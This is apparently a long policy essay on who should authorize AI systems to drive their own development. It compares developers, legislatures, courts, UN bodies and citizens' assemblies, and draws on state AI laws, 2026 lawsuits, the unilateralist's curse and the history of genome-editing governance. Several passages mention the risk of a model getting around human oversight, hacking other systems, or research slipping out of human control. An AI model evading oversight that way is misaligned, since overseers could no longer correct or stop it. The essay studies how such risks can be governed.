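California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with internal use directly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds the two laws' provisions nearly identical. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and must review those assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also send regulators a confidential summary of its internal-use assessments every quarter and note in any incident report whether internal use was involved.

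These duties require developers to assess and report, but neither state's regulator has to agree before a developer gives its agents more to do. The regulator receives a summary of an assessment that the company wrote using a method the company chose. The summary could still matter, because a false or careless one may create legal trouble that a broken voluntary promise would not.

The review is also tied to a decision about a model, but the developer may keep handing research over to AI long after that decision. A developer could approve extensive internal use in January, then remove human checks one by one until June. Quarterly summaries might reveal this, but they would come too late if AI were rapidly speeding up its own development. If a year of progress at today's rate took five weeks, each summary would cover more than two and a half years' worth.

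Another weakness of SB 53 is that it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. One aim of automated research is to get the same ability from less computation. A developer that succeeded could build a more capable successor that fell below that threshold.

The European Union's position is less settled. Kwon and Casper read its AI Act as covering systems that a company deploys internally within the EU, though key boundaries remain untested. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment and gives arguments on both sides. The hardest case would be a model that an American developer runs only in the United States and never offers to Europeans. For powerful general-purpose models that the Act does cover, the accompanying Code of Practice leaves signatories discretion over how to implement it.

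### Directors' duties

Company law also gives directors a reason to pay attention. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware courts have held since the 1996 *Caremark* case that directors must make a good-faith effort to learn about serious risks. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* applies this line of cases to self-improving AI. Directors can be liable if they set up no system for reporting such risks to the board, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. A 2023 ruling involving McDonald's extended the duty to officers, so it could apply to a chief technology officer who designed the self-improvement loop.

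The argument is plausible for a company whose main product depends on automated research. In a 2019 case, Delaware's Supreme Court required board-level reporting on "mission-critical" risks. Losing control of the research would seem to qualify, though no court has yet ruled that it does. Claimants must also show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness. After hackers used updates from the software company SolarWinds to break into thousands of customers' networks, its shareholders sued the directors for poor oversight of cybersecurity. They lost because they could not show bad faith.

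*Caremark* requires directors to be informed. Directors who received full reports on a plan for unsupervised AI research, asked sensible questions and approved it would probably have met that duty. Shareholders can sue directors who breach it, but usually after the harm has occurred, which is a poor remedy for a step that may be irreversible.

Anthropic's directors have a broader duty because it is a public benefit corporation. They must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware's statute, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, so the public cannot. Financial pressure also favors automation. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and claiming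 that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

### The White House accord and the Commerce order

The American president has so far mostly left the decision with the companies. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

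Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

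Monitoring during training could detect problems in automated research, and a determined board committee might stop them. But the accord addresses whether a company's controls work, not how much research the company may automate once they do. The committee that comes closest to deciding this is made up of the company's own directors.

The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text acknowledges that laws might eventually follow. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

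Three months earlier, in June, the same administration's Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. Goldstein (2026) writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the department cited national security concerns without defining them. The executive branch evidently did not need a new licensing law to restrict a specific company's models at short notice.

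This power is limited because the order controlled only who could use the models. A company could comply while letting an AI system do all of its research. If "all foreign nationals" included Anthropic's own staff, the order would also have restricted who could use the models inside the laboratory. The order is also a poor example of legitimate authorization because the concerns behind it were undefined. A developer cannot easily plan around such concerns, and the public cannot judge whether the government applied the right test.

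### How the developers see their own standing

Anthropic's policy states that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, deciding which of them must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough. If national governments do this, the company wants them to harmonize their standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of both the people who build it and "the societies that govern it", and proposes principles for legislation.

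This position is in tension with a business plan built on AI systems that drive their own development. Anthropic answers that it cannot wait for a regulator that does not exist while its competitors move ahead. That may justify continuing the research, but it does not give the people affected a reason to accept the company's decisions as legitimate.

In June, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Goldstein supports the company's warning but notes that its analysis of how to manage the transition never mentions China. An American regulator could take the decision away from American companies but would have no authority over Chinese ones.

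## Choosing who should decide

Taking the decision away from developers helps only if somebody else would make it better. A president, a judge or a UN body could claim the job, and each would do some parts of it well and others badly. Six tests help compare them. The people affected should have a say. The decider should understand the question, answer to somebody for the result and have no stake in a particular answer. Its decision should bind everyone able to act, and it should come in time.

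### Where the tests come from

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea that affected people deserve a say to a maxim in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." The political theorist Robert Dahl gave the idea its modern form, which holds that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could give people a claim to vote in other countries' elections. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

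Robert Goodin accepted that kind of conclusion in an influential 2007 article on enfranchising all affected interests. He argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. He included everyone possibly affected because whom a decision actually affects depends on what the decider chooses, so nobody can use the outcome to work out who should have taken part.

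This principle is unworkable for school budgets, but it is less strange for AI-driven AI development. Fung and Gray open with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulfur into the atmosphere, which helps some countries and brings others worse storms. A developer that set off an intelligence explosion from a Texas data centre would be in a similar position. A narrower principle gives a say only to people under a government's authority, so only American voters would decide about American companies. That principle is better suited to taxes than to a technology that could upend the lives of people American law doesn't govern.

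People can have a say without having an equal vote, for example through a right to speak at a hearing or a law that makes the decider study the effects on them. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses ways of weighting votes, such as giving more weight to people with more at stake in a particular decision, or giving everyone the same total voting power and letting them use it on the decisions they care about most. Either would be hard to apply here. A patient who might live to see a cure and a worker who might lose a job both have a lot at stake, in opposite directions, and nobody knows how much.

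Future people are a harder problem, because they cannot vote, speak or choose a representative. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now, except our close descendants, so leaving them out does not violate the principle. Such claims usually rest on the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. A large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, and so eventually which people exist. Someone born in 2150 because of a decision made in 2027 cannot complain that they would have been better off without it.

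Even if that is right about individuals, it seems to miss the worry that everyone alive in 2150, whoever they are, might have no control over the machines around them. No voting rule fixes this. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, holds that an ideal democracy could let anyone vote but would still limit what they could vote on. He was not writing about AI, but a vote that stopped all later voters from deciding a matter seems a good candidate for such a limit.

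Competence is easier to justify, since a decider who cannot tell a contained system from a dangerous one would only be guessing. But knowing more than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. The philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy" (recounted in Rost 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). Dahl also doubted that any identifiable group had the knowledge and virtue that rule by experts would demand. A legislature can hire experts to make up for what it doesn't know, but experts have no similar way to gain authority.

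Rost argues that theories of legitimate government assume overseers can roughly follow what they oversee. When they can't, checks that normally back each other up fail together, because they all depend on the same ability to evaluate. Rost was analysing a superintelligent AI in a governing role, which is quite different from today's research agents. The argument is nonetheless a reason to settle who decides while people can still judge the evidence.

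Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea of accountability, which requires that other people can see what the decider did, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences if the justification fails. Philip Pettit's theory of freedom is more demanding. In his view, anyone with an unchecked power to interfere in your life dominates you, even if they never use it. A careful and generous developer would therefore still dominate people who could not contest its decisions.

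The rule that nobody should judge their own case applies to more than the profit motive. Governments want military advantage and scientists want to do interesting work, so they also have a stake in the decision.

Reach and speed are more practical matters. Political theorists often favour subsidiarity, which means leaving a decision to the lowest level that can handle it effectively. Greely could accept different rules on heritable genome editing in Germany and Singapore for roughly this reason, since an edited child in one country has little effect on people in the other. When the effects cross borders, the lowest level that can handle the decision effectively may be international.

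Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace ordinary policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. Whoever decides needs speed mainly to stop development. Permission that comes three months late does real harm by delaying the benefits, but a stop order that late might miss most of the explosion.

### The unilateralist's curse

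There is a mathematical argument for reach. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. All want what is best for everyone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the step would do good. If the step is harmful, most will probably see that and hold back, but a single member who misjudges it can still take it. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. One grazier, Thomas Austin, thought a few could do little harm and released them, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

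Suppose that letting AI systems drive their own development would be a mistake, and that each developer able to do it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. One developer then gets the answer right 95% of the time. Two developers both get it right 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, or about 90%. If p is each developer's chance of error and N is the number of developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

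1 − (1 − p)^N

For five developers this is about 23%, and for twenty it is about 64%, although no individual developer is more reckless. The risk also grows each time developers reconsider the question. Five developers that reconsider it for each of four new models run the same 64% risk as twenty that consider it once, if their errors are independent each time.

The 5% is an illustration. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, the chance of error depends on how bad the act is, and hardly anyone misjudges a plainly disastrous one. When the harm is about as large as a typical error in estimating it, the chance that at least one of four actors makes a mistake is roughly one half. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone acts for the common good. Developers have commercial reasons to go ahead as well, so the real risk could be higher.

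Giving every actor a veto produces the opposite error. If an act is worthwhile, and each of five veto-holders independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 23% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's five permanent members as an example. Majority rule makes both errors unlikely if people make their mistakes independently, because three of the five would have to be wrong at once.

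The deciders' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers use similar tests, read the same papers and hire each other's staff. Suppose each decider still errs 5% of the time, but in 3 cases out of 100 a flaw in their shared evidence misleads all five, and their remaining mistakes are independent. The last column below gives the results.

| Rule for five deciders | Harmful act goes ahead | Worthwhile act blocked | Harmful act goes ahead, with some shared errors |
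|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may proceed | 23% | About 1 in 3 million | 13% |
| Three must agree | 0.12% | 0.12% | 3% |
| All must agree | About 1 in 3 million | 23% | 3% |

Shared errors make solo action somewhat less dangerous, because the mistakes cluster in the same cases. But they make voting much less reliable. Majority rule fails in one case in 33 instead of about one in 900, and requiring unanimity does no better. If the deciders shared all their errors, every rule would fail 5% of the time, the same as a single decider. Someone designing a vote should therefore worry less about the number of voters than about whether they have different sources of evidence.

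It also matters who gets to vote. The simplest electorate is everyone able to take the step, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that this can skew the result by leaving out actors who never prepared for the step because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among frontier developers would be especially skewed, since it would leave out every researcher who, for safety reasons, declined to build frontier models. However, there is a case for excluding an actor that plans to go ahead whatever the result.

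A developer that cannot arrange a vote can still correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence the more rivals it has. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With two actors, each should wait until its estimate reaches 0.54 times the size of a typical error, and with four, 1.0 times. Developers can do this without talking to one another, but each must know roughly how many rivals are making the same choice and trust them to be equally cautious.

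The obvious objection is that people acting alone have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. This reply is only partly convincing as history, but that matters less here because a leaker exposes the powerful to scrutiny, whereas a developer acting alone would add to its own power.

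### Developers and scientists

Developers do well on competence and speed because they know their systems better than anyone outside and can stop a training run within hours. They do badly on almost everything else because, as Anthropic's policy illustrates, the people who decide work for a company whose business depends on the decision, and outsiders can't overturn it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from courts' use of sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments, and considered the voluntary commitments the weakest in design. These are one analyst's judgments, and Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses.

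Developers could try to decide together, which would deal with the curse among themselves, but they disagree. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Agreement might also be illegal. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. Whatever the merits of that suit, customers have good reason to distrust rivals that agree on how fast to improve their products. A government could remove much of the difficulty by setting the limit itself.

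The scientific community has a better record, and the usual example is Asilomar. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could work out the safety issues. Scientists observed the halt even though it had no legal force. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, agreed on safety guidelines and lifted the halt. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a case of a group escaping the curse by building a procedure for deciding together. Greely, in his Stanford Law School essay, calls it the most famous story of scientific self-regulation and notes that it led to official oversight in the United States and abroad.

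Its critics object to who set the agenda. The organizers limited it to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, which many outsiders would have wanted to discuss. Hurlbut complains that experts in this tradition frame the problem before the public is involved. By the time others join, the discussion is about how to proceed safely, and asking whether to proceed at all is awkward.

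The 2015 appeal on heritable editing began in a similar way, at an invitation-only workshop in Napa Valley. Hurlbut notes that the participants described themselves as "interested stakeholders". Greely recalls that the discussions were probably confidential and that only two of the 18 signatories were not scientists. A draft circulated less than two weeks after the meeting. Greely's defense of the appeal is fair, because the signatories asked for a wider debate and did not try to settle the matter themselves. He wrote that his own view should not govern: "The people, through their governments, should govern."

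Hurlbut's criticism applies more strongly to AI. Biologists at Asilomar had careers at stake, but many of the leading experts on automating AI research work for, or own shares in, the companies that want to do it. If they frame the question as how to make automation safe enough, they have already assumed that someone should do it. Scientists also have little power over a colleague who ignores them. Asilomar succeeded in a small field that depended heavily on public grants, whereas frontier developers can fund themselves.

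### Governments and courts

A national executive can act quickly and enforce its decisions. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that speed, but also its drawback, because the department kept its reasons secret. An executive can hire technical staff and see classified intelligence that no company has. It answers to voters, though only every few years and for all its decisions at once. Its main conflict of interest is strategic, because a government that fears losing a race to a rival may want automated research for its own armed forces. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) attributes the Trump administration's reluctance to regulate AI on a large scale to fears about competing with China.

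Legislatures have the strongest claim to represent the people affected, at least within one country. Their members debate in public, hear from opponents and can lose their seats. Greely admired how the British Parliament held a free vote on mitochondrial replacement before a regulator could license any clinic to offer it. But legislatures are slow, and most members know little about AI. Both weaknesses matter less if the legislature sets the terms beforehand and leaves individual cases to an agency. It would still have to state clearly what the agency may not permit, or it would be handing the decision to the executive.

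Courts become involved when legislatures have not acted. On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. Granting the second request would come close to banning AI-driven AI development.

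The nonprofit plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices, and on public nuisance, the law against harms to the public at large. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, beginning with recursive self-improvement. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threats.

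Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and cites a warning in Anthropic's share filing that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is a good argument for deciding in advance, because a company that couldn't pay for the damage has too little to fear from a lawsuit afterwards. But it does not show that a court should decide. No court had ruled by mid-November, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers were sceptical about suing to prevent such a disaster.

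In two other sets of cases, states are asking judges for something more like a permission requirement. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Claims Journal also reports that eight states want orders barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A judge who granted such an order would presumably have to decide whether a given model was aligned, and specialists have no agreed test for that.

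Judges are independent, give reasons and hear both sides, which are important strengths. But they hear only the parties in front of them, and an order binds mainly the companies named in it. A developer the order doesn't name, or one in another country, could carry on. Courts are probably better at checking whether another decision-maker followed the law than at granting the permission themselves.

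### International bodies and citizens' assemblies

Only an international arrangement could have the reach needed to address the curse. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted countries to be open about serious incidents and near misses. According to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), he also said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, a position close to the all-affected principle.

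The UN already has two bodies that might contribute. The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a voice, and that an Independent International Scientific Panel gives them all the same evidence. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate their risks. Shared evidence helps poorer countries that can't gather their own. But it can also lead countries to make the same mistakes, which makes a vote less reliable, so the panel would do well to publish its members' disagreements.

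Guterres asked for a framework, and none of this gives the UN power to authorize or forbid anything. If the decision went to the Security Council, the United States and China would each have a veto, and both have AI developers to protect. A vote of all member states would avoid the veto, but a government may not represent its people, and the countries with the data centres might ignore the result.

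A smaller agreement among willing countries and companies would be easier to reach, but it would cover less. If the United States or China stayed out, developers there could carry on unless they had signed the agreement, and any company that did sign would be bound only voluntarily, without a government to enforce its commitment.

Organizers of a global citizens' assembly would choose ordinary people from many countries by lottery, pay them for their time, and have them question experts before making recommendations. The assembly could include people from countries that have no AI developer and little influence at the UN. Most members would have no financial interest in the answer and would not be running for election. The results of earlier assemblies bear on whether this would work, but the design itself has clear limits. Voters could not remove members, and the assembly could not enforce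 its conclusions. The staff who choose the experts and write the briefing papers could also frame the question much as the scientists did at Asilomar.

The ratings below are rough and assume a reasonably well-run version of each candidate.

| Candidate | Say for those affected | Competence | Accountability | Freedom from conflicts | Reach | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Almost none | High | Low | Low | Its own models | Fast |
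| Scientific community | Little | High | Low | Mixed | Willing scientists | Moderate |
| National executive | Its own voters, indirectly | Can hire it | Moderate | Mixed | One country | Fast |
| Legislature | Its own voters | Can hire it | High | Mixed | One country | Slow |
| Courts | The parties | Limited | Moderate | High | Mainly the defendants | Usually slow |
| International body | Governments | Can hire it | Low | Mixed | Participating states | Slow |
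| Global citizens' assembly | A sample of everyone | After briefing | Low | High | None of its own | Slow |

### The case against concentrating the decision

No candidate passes every test. Giving the least bad one sole control would lift the unilateralist's curse, but so would letting the tallest member of the group decide, as Bostrom and colleagues note. Either rule would make everyone depend on a single decision-maker's judgment and honesty.

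Chan and colleagues warn that a government with badly designed powers could slow research at every company except one it favoured. Even without open corruption, an official could approve the favoured company's safety case in a week and send its rivals' back for more testing, or a military programme could claim an exemption. The winner might then gain a lead that no later election or court could undo.

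Jeremy Howard (2026), an AI researcher and educator, makes a more radical argument for spreading power out. He says that if a company wants to slow recursive self-improvement, whoever has the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access to it. He argues that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and no company could use its lead to get further ahead. He accuses Anthropic of doing the opposite by letting its own researchers use its best model. Howard himself does not want a slowdown and would rather open up self-improvement and make it as democratic as possible.

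His proposal exposes a weakness in the developers' position, since a company that calls for restraint while using its best model to build the next one is asking others to trust it with a growing lead. But the proposal would not stop or slow AI development. A rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one and take the lead, and the old leader would then be free to catch up. That may still be better than having a permanent winner.

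Wide access also increases the number of actors who could make the mistake. On the earlier figures, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 23% with five actors to 64% with twenty. Howard could answer that the calculation assumes the act is harmful, and that many competing developers might keep each other in check. That depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers, which Chan and colleagues expect to be more likely in cybersecurity than in biology.

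The two sides are partly talking about different things, because access to a model is separable from permission to let it run its own development. A government could leave thousands of people free to use and study a model while requiring a joint decision before anyone let it direct its own development. That would address much of Howard's concern about power without giving every user the ability to start this process. The arrangement would fail if anyone with the model and enough computing power could start it unnoticed.

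The joint decision can be divided among several bodies. A legislature could set the terms after hearing from a citizens' assembly, an agency could apply them to each request, and courts could check that the agency treated companies alike. To cover developers abroad, the government would need other countries with frontier developers to agree to apply similar terms. Requiring more approvals makes wrongful refusals more likely. If three bodies must all agree, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, they will block a worthwhile proposal about 14% of the time. That may be tolerable, because a developer can apply again after a wrongful refusal, while the effects of a wrongful approval may be permanent. The extra approvals protect people only if the bodies can reach different conclusions, because three bodies that all rely on the developer's own test results will tend to miss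 the same flaw.

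## Setting conditions for safety and public agreement

Whoever decides whether AI systems may drive their own development will need conditions that must be met first. In 2015, biologists set two such conditions for heritable human genome editing, that the technique be safe and that the public agree to its use. By 2018, the organizers of the international summits on genome editing had dropped the second condition from their statements, and nobody had worked out how to tell whether the public agreed.

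### From "consensus" to "dialogue"

*On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015) presents the conclusions of the committee that organized the 2015 summit, led by the biologist David Baltimore. The committee wrote that any clinical use would be "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and "there is broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Even a perfectly safe technique would therefore have had to wait for public agreement. That agreement also had to be about a particular application, so consensus on editing out cystic fibrosis would not have counted as consensus on editing for height.

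The committee did not say whose consensus it meant, how anyone would measure it or who would announce it. It accepted that each nation has final authority over what happens on its territory, but added that all nations share the human genome. That suggests the consensus should extend beyond one country, but doesn't quite require it.

The National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) replaced the second condition, public agreement, with "broad ongoing participation and input" from the public, so trials would not depend on the public's agreement. The report concluded that trials of heritable editing might be permissible after much more research, under ten criteria. Doctors could use editing only to prevent a serious disease, only where no reasonable alternative existed, and only to turn a harmful gene into a version already common among healthy people. They would also need plans to follow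 the resulting families for generations.

The 2017 committee acknowledged that people might support its list for different reasons. Enthusiasts could accept it as due care, doubters might think it strict enough to prevent the harms they feared, and opponents might conclude that no trial would ever pass. The committee also admitted that terms such as "serious disease" were "necessarily vague". Such a list is a practical way to get people with different values to sign one document, but it postpones their disagreement until somebody applies for a trial.

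The second summit opened in Hong Kong in November 2018, just after He Jiankui announced the birth of the twins. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) still called clinical use irresponsible, but said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials, meaning the steps that take a technique from the laboratory to patients. Its criteria included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects", but not consensus. The organizers predicted that public acceptance would vary from place to place and that policies would differ accordingly. Five of the committee's 14 members had also served on the 2015 committee.

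An international commission then worked out what the pathway would require. Its 2020 report reused the words "unless and until" but applied them only to safety. According to the International Science Council's reproduction of the recommendation, nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until it is clearly possible "to efficiently and reliably make precise genomic changes without undesired changes". No technique had met that criterion, according to the Royal Society's *Heritable genome editing not yet ready to be tried safely and effectively in humans* (2020). The commission also recommended "extensive societal dialogue" before any country decided whether to allow clinical use, but a country could meet that recommendation even if the dialogue showed that its people were bitterly divided.

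The commission treated ethical and social questions as outside its task. Scully (2020), in *Heritable human genome editing*, agreed with critics that nobody can separate the science so neatly from social values, but welcomed the commission's openness about what it had left out. The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) does list what a national debate should cover, including the views of patients and their families, religious objections, cost and long-term effects on society.

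In 2016 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, listed heritable human genome editing under "prohibited research activities". In 2021 it split that category in two and moved heritable editing into the part labeled "currently not permitted". *Heritable human genome editing is 'currently not permitted'* points out that the labels barely differ, since anything prohibited is currently not permitted and a prohibition can also end. The BMJ's *Heritable human genome editing* (2021) treats the new category as an extra step on the way from "prohibited" to "permitted".

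A letter republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of heritable editing, identified a more serious problem. One page of the guidelines described the new category as "currently unsafe" without mentioning ethics, while another page mentioned ethics for both categories. If safety is the only objection, better techniques would remove it. According to ISSCR (2025), the society's 2025 revision changed only the section on embryo models, so the category remains.

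The third summit, in London in 2023, partly reversed direction. Its organizers said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" and that public debate was "important for resolving whether this technology should be used". Their statement restored the word "whether" but not the phrase "broad societal consensus".

### Retreat or clarification

Critics see a retreat from earlier positions on heritable editing. *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* (Dickenson, Hasson and Darnovsky, 2020) said that the old consensus against heritable changes had "collapsed" and that scientists were drawing a roadmap that assumed editing would go ahead. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit* welcomed the 2023 wording but described the organizers as "furiously backpedaling" from the consensus condition. The Hastings Center's *Should We Edit the Human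 Germline* criticizes the summits for mostly helping research continue and doing little to make people ask whether anyone should edit the germline at all.

In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, Baltimore and Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the London summit, defend the sequence of statements. They argue that such statements were never "set in stone" and that the later ones reaffirmed and clarified the first. The 2015 text itself called for regular reconsideration as science advanced and social views changed.

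They are right that the safety condition was clarified: "relevant safety and efficacy issues" became a fairly definite demand for precise edits without unwanted ones. But the organizers replaced the condition of public consensus with conditions that are easier to meet. Clarifying it would have meant saying who must agree and how to find out. The 2015 text also asked people to revisit clinical use, which most naturally means checking again whether its conditions hold.

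Françoise Baylis, a Canadian bioethicist who helped organize the first and third summits, describes the change in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing* (2019). After He's announcement, Baltimore repeated that clinical use would be irresponsible without broad societal consensus, but his own committee's statement that week omitted this condition. Weeks later, the heads of the American academies and the Chinese academy called for broad scientific consensus and for society's agreement on how to proceed. Baylis suspects the real objection to the original condition was that scientists would have had to share the decision.

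Nobody has yet taken advantage of the weaker wording. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge know of no further attempts at heritable editing, though they are reluctant to credit the statements for that. People drafting terms for AI can probably learn more from the omission in 2015 than from the one in 2018, because a condition is easy to drop when nobody can check it and show that it is still unmet.

### What would count as agreement

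Alta Charo, a lawyer who co-chaired the 2017 committee, thought the condition was unworkable. Baylis quotes her asking whether consensus meant a majority, a poll or a vote, and concluding that global consensus was "simply impossible". Baylis replies that consensus requires neither unanimity nor a bare majority, and that much of its value lies in how people treat one another while they seek it. She concedes that it may prove unattainable but thinks the attempt is worthwhile anyway (Baylis 2023, in *Human Genome Editing*). Her argument is a good reason to hold the discussion, but a regulator couldn't use it to judge when the discussion has succeeded.

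Polls are the cheapest way to gauge public agreement. Rueda, Segers and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory gaps challenge the public governance of heritable human genome editing*, cite a social media survey with respondents from 185 countries, most of whom supported genome editing for therapy and opposed it for enhancing children. Attitudes in some Asian countries were more favorable to enhancement. Rueda and colleagues warn that respondents often know little about the subject, and that a majority's approval does not make a practice right.

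Public opinion also changes. In vitro fertilization met with hostility at first but became ordinary, and Rueda and colleagues cite experiments in which people objected less to an enhancement once they saw it as common. This gives a clinic or developer an incentive to proceed without public agreement, since making the practice familiar may produce that agreement. Drafters who want the condition to restrain anyone should therefore require public opinion to be tested before the practice begins.

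A parliamentary vote gives a clear answer with legal force, but only for one country. Britain's Parliament approved mitochondrial replacement in 2015, but its regulator did not permit its use until December 2016. By then a New York clinic had modified an embryo and arranged for the transfer and birth in Mexico, avoiding American law. A clinic in Ukraine used a related technique to treat infertility, a purpose British legislators had not approved. National laws can still reveal a pattern across countries. Baylis cites a 2014 survey of 39 countries in which 25 banned heritable editing by law and four by guidelines, so any political consensus those laws expressed was against the practice.

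In September 2022, Britain held a citizens' jury, a small citizens' assembly, on embryo editing. According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022), the organizers recruited through patient groups, received 95 eligible applications and picked 21 people at random within quotas. All 21 had personal experience of genetic disease. The organizers deliberately over-represented women, ethnic minorities and people who had considered having their embryos tested.

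After four days of questioning experts and deliberating, the jurors voted on whether there were any circumstances in which the government "should consider changing the law" to allow editing of embryos for serious genetic conditions. Seventeen said yes and four said no. The majority wanted editing allowed only where no alternative existed, only for an agreed set of conditions, and never for enhancement. They also wanted it to be free through the public health service. Some in the minority could not support it while disabled people faced so much inequality.

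This was easy to agree to, since a juror could vote yes while opposing every current proposal. The organizers also told the jurors to assume that editing would always be accurate. That kept the debate on ethics, but it meant the jury agreed to a technique that did not exist. If an assembly on AI assumed that successor systems would be safe, it would leave out the issue most likely to worry its members.

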